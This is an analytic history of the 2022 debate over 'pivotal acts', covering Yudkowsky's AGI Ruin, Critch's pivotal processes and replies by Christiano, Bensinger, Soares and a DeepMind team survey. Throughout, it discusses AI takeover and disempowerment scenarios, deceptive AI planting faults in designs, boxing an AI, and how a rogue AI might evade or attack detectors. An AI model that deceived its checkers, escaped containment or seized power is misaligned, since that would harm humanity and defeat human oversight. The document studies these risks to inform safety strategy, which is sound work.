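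If people who give up the plan have a 10% chance of removing the danger through cooperation, the risk without the plan is 45%, and the most risk the plan can add before it does more harm than good falls from 12.5 points to 6.25. If cooperation is as likely to succeed as the plan, the plan can't add any risk. But if cooperation is a hundred times less likely to work, as Wentworth's estimate implies, the limit falls only to about 12.4 points. Whether the plan is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how likely governments are to act.

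### Would governments listen?

Wentworth's main argument was that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He asked what would make governments treat AI differently. He thought AI was the harder case, because people know what a plague looks like and nobody makes a fortune from gain-of-function research.

The United States still hadn't banned it more than two years later. According to Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024), the National Institutes of Health had funded such work hoping to better predict, prevent and treat pandemics, though its leaders acknowledged that without strict oversight the research could start a pandemic. Scientists needed a government committee's approval to get federal money for it.

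Several people thought the comparison was weak. One commenter argued that a dangerous pathogen threatens individuals much more than it threatens governments, whereas an AI that could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, and states act to protect themselves. In a later discussion, someone noted that the United States had already restricted sales of AI chips to China, a costly policy with no equivalent in gain-of-function research. Another participant asked why anyone would draw a confident conclusion from a single case. A fair test would count how often governments acted in time across many dangerous technologies.

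Others suggested trying to ban gain-of-function research as practice for regulating AI. Campaigners would learn what works, and if they failed, they wouldn't have turned the AI industry or a political party against AI regulation.

Critch's plan could also fail by encouraging AI development. One commenter expected impressive demonstrations to put far more pressure on companies to build AI than on governments to restrict it. So the plan needs both governments that react and demonstrations, from systems that are not yet dangerous, that alarm people more than they tempt them to build AI. Wentworth later wrote that he should lose some credit for his comment, since the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development over the following year, though he still didn't expect a ban.

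### Politics in place of technology

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that technical and political ability can substitute for each other. Somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler of the whole world would need no AI. Neither is realistic, so any practical plan needs some of both. The commenter wanted to use the weakest AIs that could do the job, because weaker systems are easier to align and test.

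This also gives people something to do before governments are interested. The commenter argued that a shock such as COVID can change officials' priorities, even though it does not make them wiser. Anyone who had already met the regulators, built the vaccine factories and designed the trials would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly. Critch liked the suggestion and said he had been thinking of writing about a similar trade-off, between doing the most good alone and respecting other people's consent.

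Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he knew of no act that would work without an AGI, which means that an AI weak enough to be safe would not be enough, even with as much political help as is realistic. Critch hoped that a company close to AGI, with alarming evidence, could get an existing authority to impose the shutdown. One reader suggested that this might not be much harder than the company creating its own authority.

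Another reader thought the pivotal act would need a more powerful AI than its supporters admitted. The reader argued that after the GPUs melted, every government would treat the team as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. The team would need an AI that could defeat all the world's armed forces, and would then have to become the government or take control of the existing ones. The whole appeal of a limited AGI was that it would be easier to build than a fully Friendly one, and the reader doubted that an AGI able to do all this safely would be much easier. Wentworth replied that a team might avoid angering governments, for example by using propaganda, though he didn't offer this as a good plan. The reader said this would still be a way of becoming the world government.

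One commenter objected instead to the second premise, which Critch had accepted. The commenter thought that a safe AI in the lead could protect people and deter attacks while the other projects continued. The leading project could also help rivals settle their conflicts, and use its profits and research to extend its lead peacefully. The commenter didn't think that blackmail would give a hostile AI much of an advantage, since a safe AI could commit in advance to retaliating or to ignoring threats. But the commenter admitted that a careful project might move more slowly and lose its lead to a careless one. So this plan works if defence against advanced AI is not much harder than attack, and if the leader can be careful without losing its lead. Otherwise, somebody still has to stop the other projects.

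### A company that finds itself able to act

Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, agreed that nobody should start a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but he thought a company that became able to carry one out perhaps should. By then the company would have learned that AGI had arrived, that the AGI's abilities had grown quickly, and that regulation had not been enough to prevent this. He suggested a norm that good people who happen to be in this position should act. He didn't expect the norm to speed up the race, because good people would be equally happy for any other good person to act, and bad people would ignore the norm.

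The norm avoids the worst of the staff problems, since nobody has to hire people to carry out a pivotal act. But rivals who know about the norm have much the same reason to fear the company as if it had a plan, unless they are sure it counts them among the good people. A company that has made no preparations may also be unable to act safely at short notice. Alexander himself worried that somebody would act without being sure their AI was aligned. He thought they would have to weigh that risk against the danger of waiting, and he asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to err in one direction. Critch's account of a staff under pressure to use its power before competitors can respond would be a reason to expect them to act too soon.

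### Trusting outsiders

The argument resumed after Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, asked people who fear that an AI will seize control of the world to consider trying to stop anyone from building it. Some of them had planned instead to build an AI that would seize control first without destroying the world. In the comments, Critch asked whether the communities around LessWrong had underrated outsiders for years and so planned more drastic actions than necessary. Since about 2017, he had been explaining the danger to Uber drivers, academics and strangers at parties, and found that they understood it easily. He cited the popularity of Wentworth's criticism as evidence that people on the forum applauded arguments against trusting outsiders.

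Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, disagreed. He said that Critch's post had been popular too, and that Wentworth had asked the obvious question. Habryka had become less hopeful about cooperating with the outside world because of how it behaved during the pandemic. He also mentioned the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, a prominent effective altruist, had stolen billions of dollars from customers. Another participant answered that this was a reason for effective altruists to trust one another less and be more willing to work with everyone else.

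Habryka accepted that outsiders could understand the danger but doubted that they would do anything useful about it, since many people who came to believe in it seemed to respond by working to make AI more capable. Another participant gave the example of OpenAI, whose founders had worried about the misuse of AI and hoped, at least at first, to make AGI safer by giving it to everyone.

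## AGI Ruin and its reception, June–August 2022

On 5 June 2022, almost seven weeks after Critch's first post, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. After several failed attempts at a well-organised version, he settled for what he described as a poorly organised list of individual rants. Several early items together make his most complete argument that somebody has to perform a pivotal act. He also uses them to defend the claim, which Critch had rejected, that nobody will stop the dangerous projects in any other way.

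Yudkowsky said he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting the chance of killing everybody below near-certainty, and that anyone who managed this could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort. He also thought the problem was solvable in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turn out to work. He expected them to have no such textbook, very little time, and only one try.

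### The argument, item by item

In item 4, Yudkowsky argues that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading group. If all the powerful groups held back together, he argues, they would only delay the danger, because weaker groups would become able to build AGI with a shrinking share of the world's computing power unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 even the big laboratories weren't united, and Yudkowsky cites Facebook AI Research as one whose leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

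In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that building something too weak to be dangerous isn't enough. A sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent FAIR from destroying the world six months later, and he thinks the same is true of most of the safe uses people suggest for AI. He therefore concludes in item 6 that while only one or a few groups have AGI, somebody must use it for a pivotal act that stops the rest.

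In item 7, Yudkowsky denies that "pivotal weak acts" exist. Such an act would use an AI weak enough to be safe without any special effort, yet able to prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and it would have to be something people can't already do without AI. Nobody in Yudkowsky's circle had named one, and he said there was no clever hidden reason for this. He argued that the people building AGI are roughly as capable as the people who want to stop them, so if the second group could succeed on its own, it could do so now. Since it can't, it needs a system that can solve problems it is far from solving itself, and such a system would not be weak enough to be safe. Critch quoted this passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and called it correct.

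Yudkowsky didn't think developers could get around this by giving an AI only the useful abilities. In item 8 he repeats his analogy from the conversations with Ngo that anything able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Item 9 compares an AGI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers give it the right properties and its operators maintain them.

*AGI Ruin* argues in item 11 that developers can't train an AI to build nanotechnology in the usual way, by letting it fail many times, because a million failed attempts would be too expensive. They also couldn't make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would therefore have to learn on safe, cheap tasks and then do something very different correctly the first time, and it would have to stay aligned when it did. In item 10, *AGI Ruin* argues that developers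 can't train alignment directly under dangerous conditions, because a dangerous, misaligned system would kill them before they could correct it.

| Premise | Items | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Several groups will soon be able to build an AI that destroys the world | 4 | A halt that governments can enforce |
| Modest improvements won't stop them | 5, 6 | Many measures that together keep the risk low |
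| People need an AI that can outthink them to stop the other groups | 7 | Evidence or persuasion that gets existing powers to act |
| An AI able to stop the other groups could also kill everybody | 7, 8, 9 | An AI that is brilliant at one useful job and poor at deception |
| Its makers can't perfect it by trial and error | 10, 11 | A large project built from small tasks that the AI can practise |

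If all five premises hold, the first group with AGI has to align a system that could destroy the world, at the first attempt, within about two years. The premise about time matters most, because if governments can enforce a lasting halt, nobody needs a pivotal AI. The premise about outthinking people is less secure than it looks, because people may be unable to stop AI projects either because they don't know how or because they can't get enough others to agree. An AI that outthinks its makers is one way to fix the first problem, but something much weaker, such as a convincing demonstration, might be enough to fix the second. In item 7, Yudkowsky treats the two kinds of failure alike.

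### An example he could disown

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky kept the GPU example from his 2021 conversation with Ngo, though he now wrote of burning the GPUs instead of melting them. He still wanted an example he could disown, because he expected every known pivotal act to stay outside the Overton window. He explained that he could disown this one because he considered it a "mild overestimate" of the power needed. If it had taken exactly the power needed, it would have been the least demanding act that works, and he would have had to defend it.

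He also used the example to test other people's alignment proposals, asking how they would apply them to a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He found that many clever-sounding proposals then failed, because the system was either too weak for the job or hard to align. The question is fair for anyone who plans to rely on a weak AI. But it assumes that the AI itself has to be about that powerful, so any plan in which AI only helps governments to act will fail automatically.

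### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022) replied on 19 June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which began with 19 points of agreement. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, possibly through an abrupt coup. He expected AI to take years, perhaps months, to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it completely. He also thought it would be hard to agree not to build powerful AI. In 2019 he had given humanity even odds of rising to a challenge of this kind, and COVID had made him less confident.

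Christiano still called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger from an unaligned one in several ways at once. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. By "free energy" he meant the openings available to a newcomer, which might include insecure computers to take over or easy money to earn. If well-behaved AIs have already secured the computers and earned the money, an escaped AI has less to grow on. None of these contributions has to be decisive, and Christiano thought that searching for a decisive one led to unrealistic pictures of what AI companies should do.

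Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe each year, and ten separate measures each remove 15% of whatever risk remains. Together they cut the yearly risk to about 4%, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe for twenty years from about 1% to about 45%. With any one of the ten missing, the chance would still be about 39%, so none of them is pivotal by itself.

This works only if the measures reach every dangerous project. If one careless laboratory ignores them all and carries a 5% yearly risk of its own, no amount of progress elsewhere will bring the total below 5%. Yudkowsky made this point about FAIR. Using up the free energy is the best answer in Christiano's list, because it limits what a careless laboratory's AI can do after it escapes and doesn't need the laboratory's cooperation. But defenders must be able to close openings faster than a more intelligent attacker finds new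 ones. Even a 4% yearly risk adds up, so people would have to keep improving their defences or eventually end the danger some other way.

Christiano was especially critical of plans in which a company gains a decisive strategic advantage and then uses it only for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. He thought the same power would let the company dictate a new world order, so states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it would be for a company to take over the world covertly, how strongly governments would respond and how toxic such a plan is.

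Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky's own estimates gave a reason to prefer government policy to a pivotal act. A policy restricting powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thought it much likelier than humanity's survival was by Yudkowsky's estimate, and a pivotal act can't be more likely to save everyone than humanity is to survive. He thought that preferring the pivotal act would take more confidence about how governments work than Yudkowsky had earned. Yudkowsky's item 4 contains a possible answer, since he thought that restrictions short of a complete halt would only delay the catastrophe. Christiano's comparison therefore depends on how long governments could keep the restrictions in force and what people did with the time.

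Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky about timing. He expected AI to become useful for research in small ways, by suggesting ideas and finding problems with them, well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could do that, he thought, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He granted that this wouldn't remove the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious that AIs will. He agreed with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn from failures before it.

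In response to item 11, about practice, Christiano argued that early AI systems will probably carry out impressive projects by training on small tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills in large collaborations, where many of the collaborators would at first be people. He thought Yudkowsky had ignored this possibility. A commenter who agreed with nearly everything else in the post read item 11 differently, as saying that an AI trained on small tasks either stays too weak to build nanotechnology or picks up general intelligence and then kills people when they ask it to build some.

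Four years of progress support Christiano's view on this point. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, posted to LessWrong that April by a writer who isn't an alignment researcher, goes through Yudkowsky's list again. The writer expected to dispute the critics as much as the list, but ended up much less impressed by Yudkowsky's arguments and more impressed by Christiano's forecasts. Companies do train AI on huge numbers of short tasks, and it has sped up software engineering and science by working closely with people. A commenter objected that this doesn't show what will happen with systems able to perform a pivotal act. The danger might stay close to zero through many generations of AI and then rise steeply between two that differ only slightly. Safety methods that had worked for years could then fail in a single upgrade, and the good record beforehand would be equally consistent with either view.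 Agents now do more of their work without people, so the human involvement that Christiano expected at the start is also a weaker safeguard than it was.

The two men also differed over whether people could check an AI's work. Yudkowsky argued in item 30 that no output people could check would be powerful enough to save the world. Christiano answered that in virtually every field, checking is much easier than inventing. He is clearly right about mathematical proofs. A design for nanomachines is harder to check, because a deceptive designer needs to hide only one fault, which the checkers have to find. A commenter on the 2026 reappraisal thought people might need months or years to make sure GPU-burning machines would attack only GPUs and not, say, the AI's off switch. So whether people can check an AI's work depends on the job they give it, and Christiano wanted it to do alignment research.

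One of Christiano's readers had privately written a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* that overlapped with Christiano's. The list included the point that a pivotal act by an aligned AI might not be the only way to prevent unaligned AIs. Yudkowsky asked why the reader had kept the list private and said that people who thought they had solutions should talk.

### The DeepMind team's opinions

On 12 August, members of DeepMind's alignment team published their opinions of all 43 items. Eight people took part anonymously, speaking for themselves and not for the company. They often agreed with an argument as Yudkowsky stated it but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and concluded that they should have scored the two separately.

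The DeepMind alignment team agreed most with the claims in "AGI Ruin" about AI's abilities, namely that the human level is nothing special, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that abilities spread beyond the tasks developers intend. The need for a pivotal act was among the four claims the team disagreed with most. The other three were that researchers confuse two kinds of alignment, that nobody can teach people to notice lethal problems by themselves, and that a world likely to survive would already have a plan. The claims that most divided the team included items 4, 5, 7 and 9, which say that people can't just decide not to build AGI, that building only a weak system wouldn't solve the problem, that no weak system could carry out a pivotal act, and that even a safe system would have to run at a level where it could kill everyone.

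Participants could also explain their ratings in writing, though not everyone commented on each item. Comments on the pivotal act items divided as follows.

| Item | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. The world can't cooperate to avoid AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5. A weak system isn't enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6. Somebody must perform a pivotal act | 1 | 2 | 2 |
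| 7. There are no weak pivotal acts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 9. A pivotal act needs a dangerous system | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 11. Safe practice won't prepare an AI for it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Item 7 did much better than item 6, but all three people who agreed with it attached a condition, such as that a pivotal act means a discrete, powerful action that changes the whole game, or that the goal is to prevent any other AGI from ever existing. The two results are compatible, because an act that strong may well need a dangerous AI but may not be necessary. As a group, the participants thought somebody had to end the acute risk period, but they rejected the assumption that a small number of actors would do it alone, in one discrete step.

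The participant who objected most strongly thought Yudkowsky had the politics backwards. Pivotal acts suggest a tiny group responsible for saving the world, but this participant expected a tiny group to want an extremely ambitious and dangerous AGI, while most of the world would prefer many limited systems that still produced a great deal of wealth. Someone would then have to represent that majority and get the others to stop. Another participant thought cooperation among Western AI companies was feasible and might be enough to end the risk period or buy time.

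One doubtful reader asked what good it would do to explain the risks unless somebody eventually stopped every owner of a computer from destroying the world. Another cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, as proof that governments can act on scientists' warnings. The reader said the treaty had cut the use of ozone-depleting CFCs by 99.7%. A third replied that CFCs, unlike AI, had never played a major part in the economy and were easy to replace. Companies were also far from restraining themselves. Asked about the team's power, one member said it could advise on DeepMind's projects but not shut them down.

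About a year later, the researcher who ran the survey was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, because work on governing AGI had progressed and more people had endorsed the warnings. Yudkowsky now wants governments to attempt what he described in item 4 as a condition nobody was likely to meet. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* cites his 2025 book with Soares as evidence against the item. It adds that training the most advanced AI now requires far more computing power and the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people, so governments could hold it back for more than two years if they were serious. A commenter defended Yudkowsky, saying he had denied only that powerful actors could hold back forever without a complete halt. This is a fair reading, but it makes item 4 a weaker reason for a pivotal act, because a delay of ten or twenty years may be long enough to solve alignment.

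### Looking for a weak pivotal act

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted much of Yudkowsky's list but not all of item 7. He suspected that some pivotal acts might be much easier than burning all GPUs. He also noted that human thinking isn't exactly safe, so people might manage a pivotal act without any AGI. He said that if he had thought of an act that would work, he wouldn't have written about it, and it certainly wouldn't have been inside the Overton window. The lack of public examples was therefore weak evidence that none existed. Yudkowsky didn't name the act he preferred, which supports this argument. But Yudkowsky's other reason, that an AI strong enough to help is strong enough to be dangerous, doesn't depend on how many people have looked for examples.

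One reader, surprised to find so little discussion of the subject, wanted a document analysing the twenty most common proposals. Because some ideas would be dangerous to publish, the reader also suggested a private essay contest. Trusted judges would publish the harmless entries and pass the promising ones to people who could act on them.

Another reader proposed keeping a slightly superhuman AI in a "box", with no access to the outside world, and asking it for a textbook on alignment. The book would contain as much work as ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao could do in twenty years, and human experts would check it. The reader argued that evolution made people better at spotting lies than at mathematics, so an AI whose abilities improved evenly might surpass them at mathematics before it could deceive them. The AI's makers could also wipe its memory, ask for the book again and compare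 the versions for planted errors.

One reply was that solving alignment is mostly not a matter of proving hard theorems. The AI would have to understand how intelligent agents behave, including deceptive ones, which is the understanding its makers least want it to have. Another was that a safe design must also resist hackers, so the AI would need to be superhumanly good at thinking like an attacker. The proposer answered that security researchers can be brilliant at their work but bad at deceiving people. They still disagreed about the order in which an AI acquires its abilities, which the DeepMind team had also listed among its main uncertainties.

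The evidence on that question is still mixed. The 2026 reappraisal argued that AI companies spend billions on training for particular skills and that an AI improves much faster at those skills than at others, contrary to item 8. Habryka replied that companies can push one skill only slightly ahead of the rest, and that training AI to write software had also made it a better lawyer. He added that the easiest skills to train are those with answers people can check, which favours building more powerful AI over aligning it. Another commenter disagreed, saying that automated safety research had produced stronger published results than automated work on AI's abilities, partly because it needs less computing power.

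Some people repeated that there are no weak pivotal acts but lost track of the reasoning. In *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a LessWrong user who had often seen the phrase but couldn't find an explanation asked what was wrong with nanobots that eat only evil AGIs. The user wondered whether hunting AGIs was too active, or illegal. Yudkowsky's reason was instead that a "weak" AI is one too limited to be dangerous, and the AI that designed these nanobots would have to be at least as capable as one that burned GPUs. The nanobots would also need to tell an evil AGI from a good one, which is harder than recognising a chip. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject lists other candidates, including one from April 2022 about AIs that do mathematics.

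In *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, published in August, Lawsen (2022) accepted that an AI weak enough to be safe by default could do almost nothing that would make the world safe. But he thought Yudkowsky had answered only the easy version of the idea. In the serious version, developers align a somewhat superhuman AI, which is too capable to be safe by default, and use it to help align the next one. Lawsen called this hope fragile. He found it extremely implausible that a method that fails once an AI understands its strategic situation could produce an AI able to solve that problem.

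A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* saw another difficulty in stopping at the useful stage. An AI that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people would be ideal for this plan, but it could also make the next AI far more capable. Its owners would have to use it for safety and not to build that successor. Lawsen thought it would be ridiculous to expect the world to coordinate on stopping such work in 2022, but no longer ridiculous if somebody could prove that a medium-strength system was planning to kill people.

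## Pivotal processes as the alternative, June–December 2022

Critch published *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* on 17 June 2022, twelve days after *AGI Ruin*. His April post had left readers asking what he wanted instead of a pivotal act. He now explained that humanity did need a large change of course, and that he objected only to one person, institution or AI system making the whole change. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out a pivotal act, but he concluded that people shouldn't encourage anyone to try to secure the world alone, because anyone able to do so would be dangerous.

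### The AI immune system

Critch's example of a pivotal outcome was an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure. A worldwide network of emitters would also shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI, using electromagnetic pulses, which can wreck electronics. Critch admitted that the example needed far more detail, but he asked readers to assume that it would make the world safe so that he could discuss how people would bring it about.

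If one institution imposes this system on everybody, it has performed a pivotal act. The same system could instead come from a pivotal process, in which some states and companies design the emitters, others install them in their own territory, and software makers secure their own products.

| | One institution imposes it | States and companies each build a part |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents | Nobody outside the institution | Each government for its own territory, and each company for its own products |
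| Who can block it | Only somebody strong enough to stop the institution | Any important state or company that refuses to take part |
| How it fails | Rivals learn of the plan and race or attack, or one mistaken or malicious operator controls every emitter | Negotiations take too long, or a rogue AI runs in a country that stayed out |

Critch thought a pivotal process would be safer than a pivotal act because it wouldn't change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier, despite the extra negotiation, because nobody would alarm the rest of the world by planning to transform it alone. Companies also wouldn't have to employ people willing to break into other companies. Critch pointed out that such employees should unnerve a chief executive, since one of them might leave with a thumb drive and use the AGI against the company for the greater good. But he didn't predict that a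 pivotal process would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less scary than his own only because it was vaguer. He asked how a "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how scary such plans are. Another commenter wondered whether every practical route to a pivotal outcome would include something outside the Overton window.

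This is a good objection to the example, because if ninety countries agree to the immune system and one doesn't, the ninety still have to decide what to do about a rogue AI in the remaining country. But the process spreads power, so no single ruler could fire all the emitters. Control by one ruler is one of the things people fear most about a pivotal act.

### How would anyone recognise a rogue AI?

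Yudkowsky had also asked whether "more secure" meant proof against attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby parts of it. An engineer answered that people can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack remotely, by having them run only fixed code and accept very few kinds of message. But a system that searches for rogue AIs can't shut out unexpected messages, because it has to inspect traffic that a rogue AI might have written.

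The engineer sketched a way to limit the damage. Many separate computers would inspect the traffic. Each could send a central supervisor only short alerts in a fixed format and a regular signal that it was still working. People would review each alert before anything fired. An attacker who took over one computer could do little except send false alerts or suppress real ones.

This leaves the problem of deciding what counts as evidence of a rogue AI. The engineer didn't know how a detector would tell one from a human hacker, an intelligence agency or a security researcher running a test. Another participant saw four possibilities, all bad. An imprecise detector would shut down everybody's computers if it fired readily, and would miss rogue AIs if it didn't. A precise detector that was never updated would have to recognise kinds of AI that didn't exist when it was built. If it were kept updated,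 a rogue AI could attack the people and software that supplied the updates.

Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one device in a billion would produce 20 false alarms a day if it checked 20 billion devices daily. The engineer also asked what would happen if a system based in the United States detected a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia, since firing at it could look like an act of war.

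The process has an advantage if each country controls the emitters on its own territory, because a false alarm then destroys some of that country's own computers and needn't start a war. But a government could choose not to fire at a dangerous project it was running itself.

One commenter thought the debate should be about specific outcomes. They could see how a world without the hardware for AGI would be safe, and in principle how an AGI could bring it about, but knew of no equally concrete plan for a pivotal process. Critch's example didn't provide one, because he had asked readers to assume it would succeed.

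### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but didn't want people to stop looking for pivotal acts. He agreed that they should look for acts that were less destructive than melting all GPUs and, more importantly, easier to align an AGI to perform. He suggested running thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, as in Yudkowsky's upload example, and having them watch the world's AGI projects and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. He thought that if the search turned up a process more likely to work than any act, people should choose the process.

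He gave four reasons for not limiting the search to processes. He guessed that something fairly local and sudden would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting GPUs. He also thought the problem was already too hard to rule out options. His third reason was that plans with many steps and participants are harder to check for flaws, and he worried that the extra steps would hide the one that saves the world. Finally, he expected committees to slow down plans that might otherwise have worked.

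Bensinger also thought Critch was using "safer" in two senses, since an action can be less likely to cause a bad outcome or less likely to be followed by one. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing led to far more harm. Similarly, a project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to be the one that destroys the world, but the world may be more likely to end.

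Suppose a careful project has an AGI and could end the danger immediately, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by mistake. If it spends another year sharing the work with governments, that chance falls to 5%. But if there is a 30% chance that a careless project destroys the world during that year, the total risk of waiting is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%. If the careless project's chance of destroying the world is only 10%, the total is 14.5%, and waiting lowers both the total risk and the careful project's own risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk of acting and waiting is equal when the careless project's chance is about 16%.

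Bensinger expected the careless projects to be close behind. He thought an AGI would destroy the world within a few years of AGI becoming possible unless somebody had completed a pivotal act or process by then, and that careful projects would be much slower than careless ones. Any unnecessary step would therefore slow the projects that most needed time, and might tempt them to take shortcuts on safety. But he strongly supported sensible, non-adversarial ways to slow the whole field before anyone had AGI. Critch also wanted regulation to begin before AGI, so they disagreed mostly about what a careful project should do if it builds AGI before regulation has worked.

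Bensinger also complained about a lack of candour. He thought humanity was in danger partly because people kept adjusting what they said to fit the Overton window, and that most people who believed in pivotal acts were already afraid to discuss them. He wanted researchers to publicly compare scenarios and assign probabilities. He thought disaster was much more likely if a team with an AGI rushed into a pivotal act at the last minute than if people had spent decades thinking about it, whereas Critch had worried about the harm that years of planning would do.

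Bensinger argued that someone who sees a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should promote pivotal processes and also try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts, so that humanity is prepared in either case. This argument works better as a defence of open discussion than of a company's plan to carry out a pivotal act, because essays don't frighten competitors the way a rival's intention to shut them down does.

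A commenter who gave planned pivotal acts only about a 2–5% chance of being the solution thought LessWrong instead stigmatized gentler proposals, which people there dismissed as unworkable. Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same odds and proposed a bargain in which each side would publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously.

Another commenter thought a company's attitude to pivotal acts hardly mattered. Once it had an aligned AGI, it could ask the AGI for advice, and the AGI would persuade it to drop a bad plan or adopt a good one. Rivals who understood this would have no reason to race harder because of the company's earlier views. But they would have to trust that the AGI was aligned and that the company would listen to it. A reader also pointed out that a pivotal process might prevent anyone from building an autonomous AGI until people had solved alignment, so the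 company would have no AGI to consult before then.

### The quarrel over the word

People had started arguing about the term "pivotal act" ten days before Critch's post. On 7 June, Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, published *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* to stop people from applying the term to any delay of AGI. One commenter suggested dropping the term, arguing that it drew an artificial line between actions that count and actions that don't, and encouraged people to invent heroic plans.

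The same commenter called the concept a "wrong-way reduction", meaning that it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. Nanobots that destroy GPUs are easier to think about than everything that affects the danger from AI, but they would be very hard to build. The commenter compared AI to a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety comes from many layers of protection that stop faults from spreading. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely, but that isn't how people usually make power plants safe. The commenter also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

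Bensinger thought these objections were too general. He argued that a rule such as "heroism never makes a big difference in real life" doesn't help anyone recognize an exception. AGI would be new, so its effects would depend on how it works, not on whether earlier events had heroes. He accepted that people can become too concrete too soon, but he thought effective altruists had mostly made the opposite mistake. In his view, a vague plan seems more hopeful than it should because its supporters never have to face its difficulties.

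The commenter replied that heroic acts can sometimes help, but that most safety comes from elsewhere. People could look for forces that push developers in the right direction, such as profit, professional culture or the usefulness of a technique. Companies may want better alignment, for instance, because aligned systems work better. Enough of these forces might gradually move the world onto a safe path without any event that seemed important at the time. The commenter didn't claim that companies' self-interest would be enough.

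The power plant is a good comparison for a single AI company, which can add layers of protection to its own systems. It is less helpful for the problem that led MIRI to pivotal acts, because one plant's protections do nothing about a careless operator elsewhere. Regulators can inspect every nuclear plant in a country, but nobody had comparable authority over the world's AI projects.

Arnold didn't necessarily disagree with the commenter, but thought that people who disliked the term should "just not use it, rather than water-down the word". He wanted people to keep asking how a plan, or several plans together, would get humanity out of the acute risk period. He thought many vague plans wouldn't do so even if people carried out all of them. The commenter agreed it was useful to ask what safe end a plan was supposed to reach.

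Other readers blamed the phrase itself. One thought it was "screaming out to be used hyperbolically" and half-seriously suggested "gigayear benefit" as a duller name. Another stopped reading Yudkowsky's Arbital article because it called stretching the definition a discourtesy, which the reader saw as making up a rule of manners for everyone. This reader decided to keep using "pivotal act" as other people did.

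### Soares: whoever is at ground zero

*Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 8 October 2022) responded to people who asked whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over everyone's future. Soares would have preferred that a competent worldwide collaboration handle the arrival of AGI. Since none existed, he thought the job would fall to "whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He endorsed more modest efforts at coordination but didn't think a unified global project was attainable.

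In Soares's account, the group that acts has no mandate except the emergency. It should only stop people from destroying themselves with AGI, and then hand the larger questions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral progress. He asked readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had been able to fix their morals in place forever, and he thought it would be just as bad if a modern company or government did the same.

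Soares was fairly optimistic about the second job. He thought people could take their time once nobody was about to destroy the world, and the alignment researchers he knew already took it for granted that they shouldn't impose their own values. He also argued that a group able to align an AGI would have to be unusually competent and sane, which made it more likely to want to give up control. He didn't propose a particular procedure because people tended to hear schemes like coherent extrapolated volition as the platform of another political faction.

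One critic was disappointed by the post and denied that any neutral process exists. The critic argued that people who reflect on their values could reach very different conclusions depending on how the reflection is organised, and that the choice of method will reflect the views of whoever makes it. The critic didn't think this was a serious problem, but wanted Soares to admit it. A defender replied that people would probably converge on important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and that individuals could settle matters like their favourite ice cream for themselves.

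The essay doesn't give outsiders any way to hold the group to its promise. A government that had only the group's word that its intentions were good would still see the group as the threat Christiano had described.

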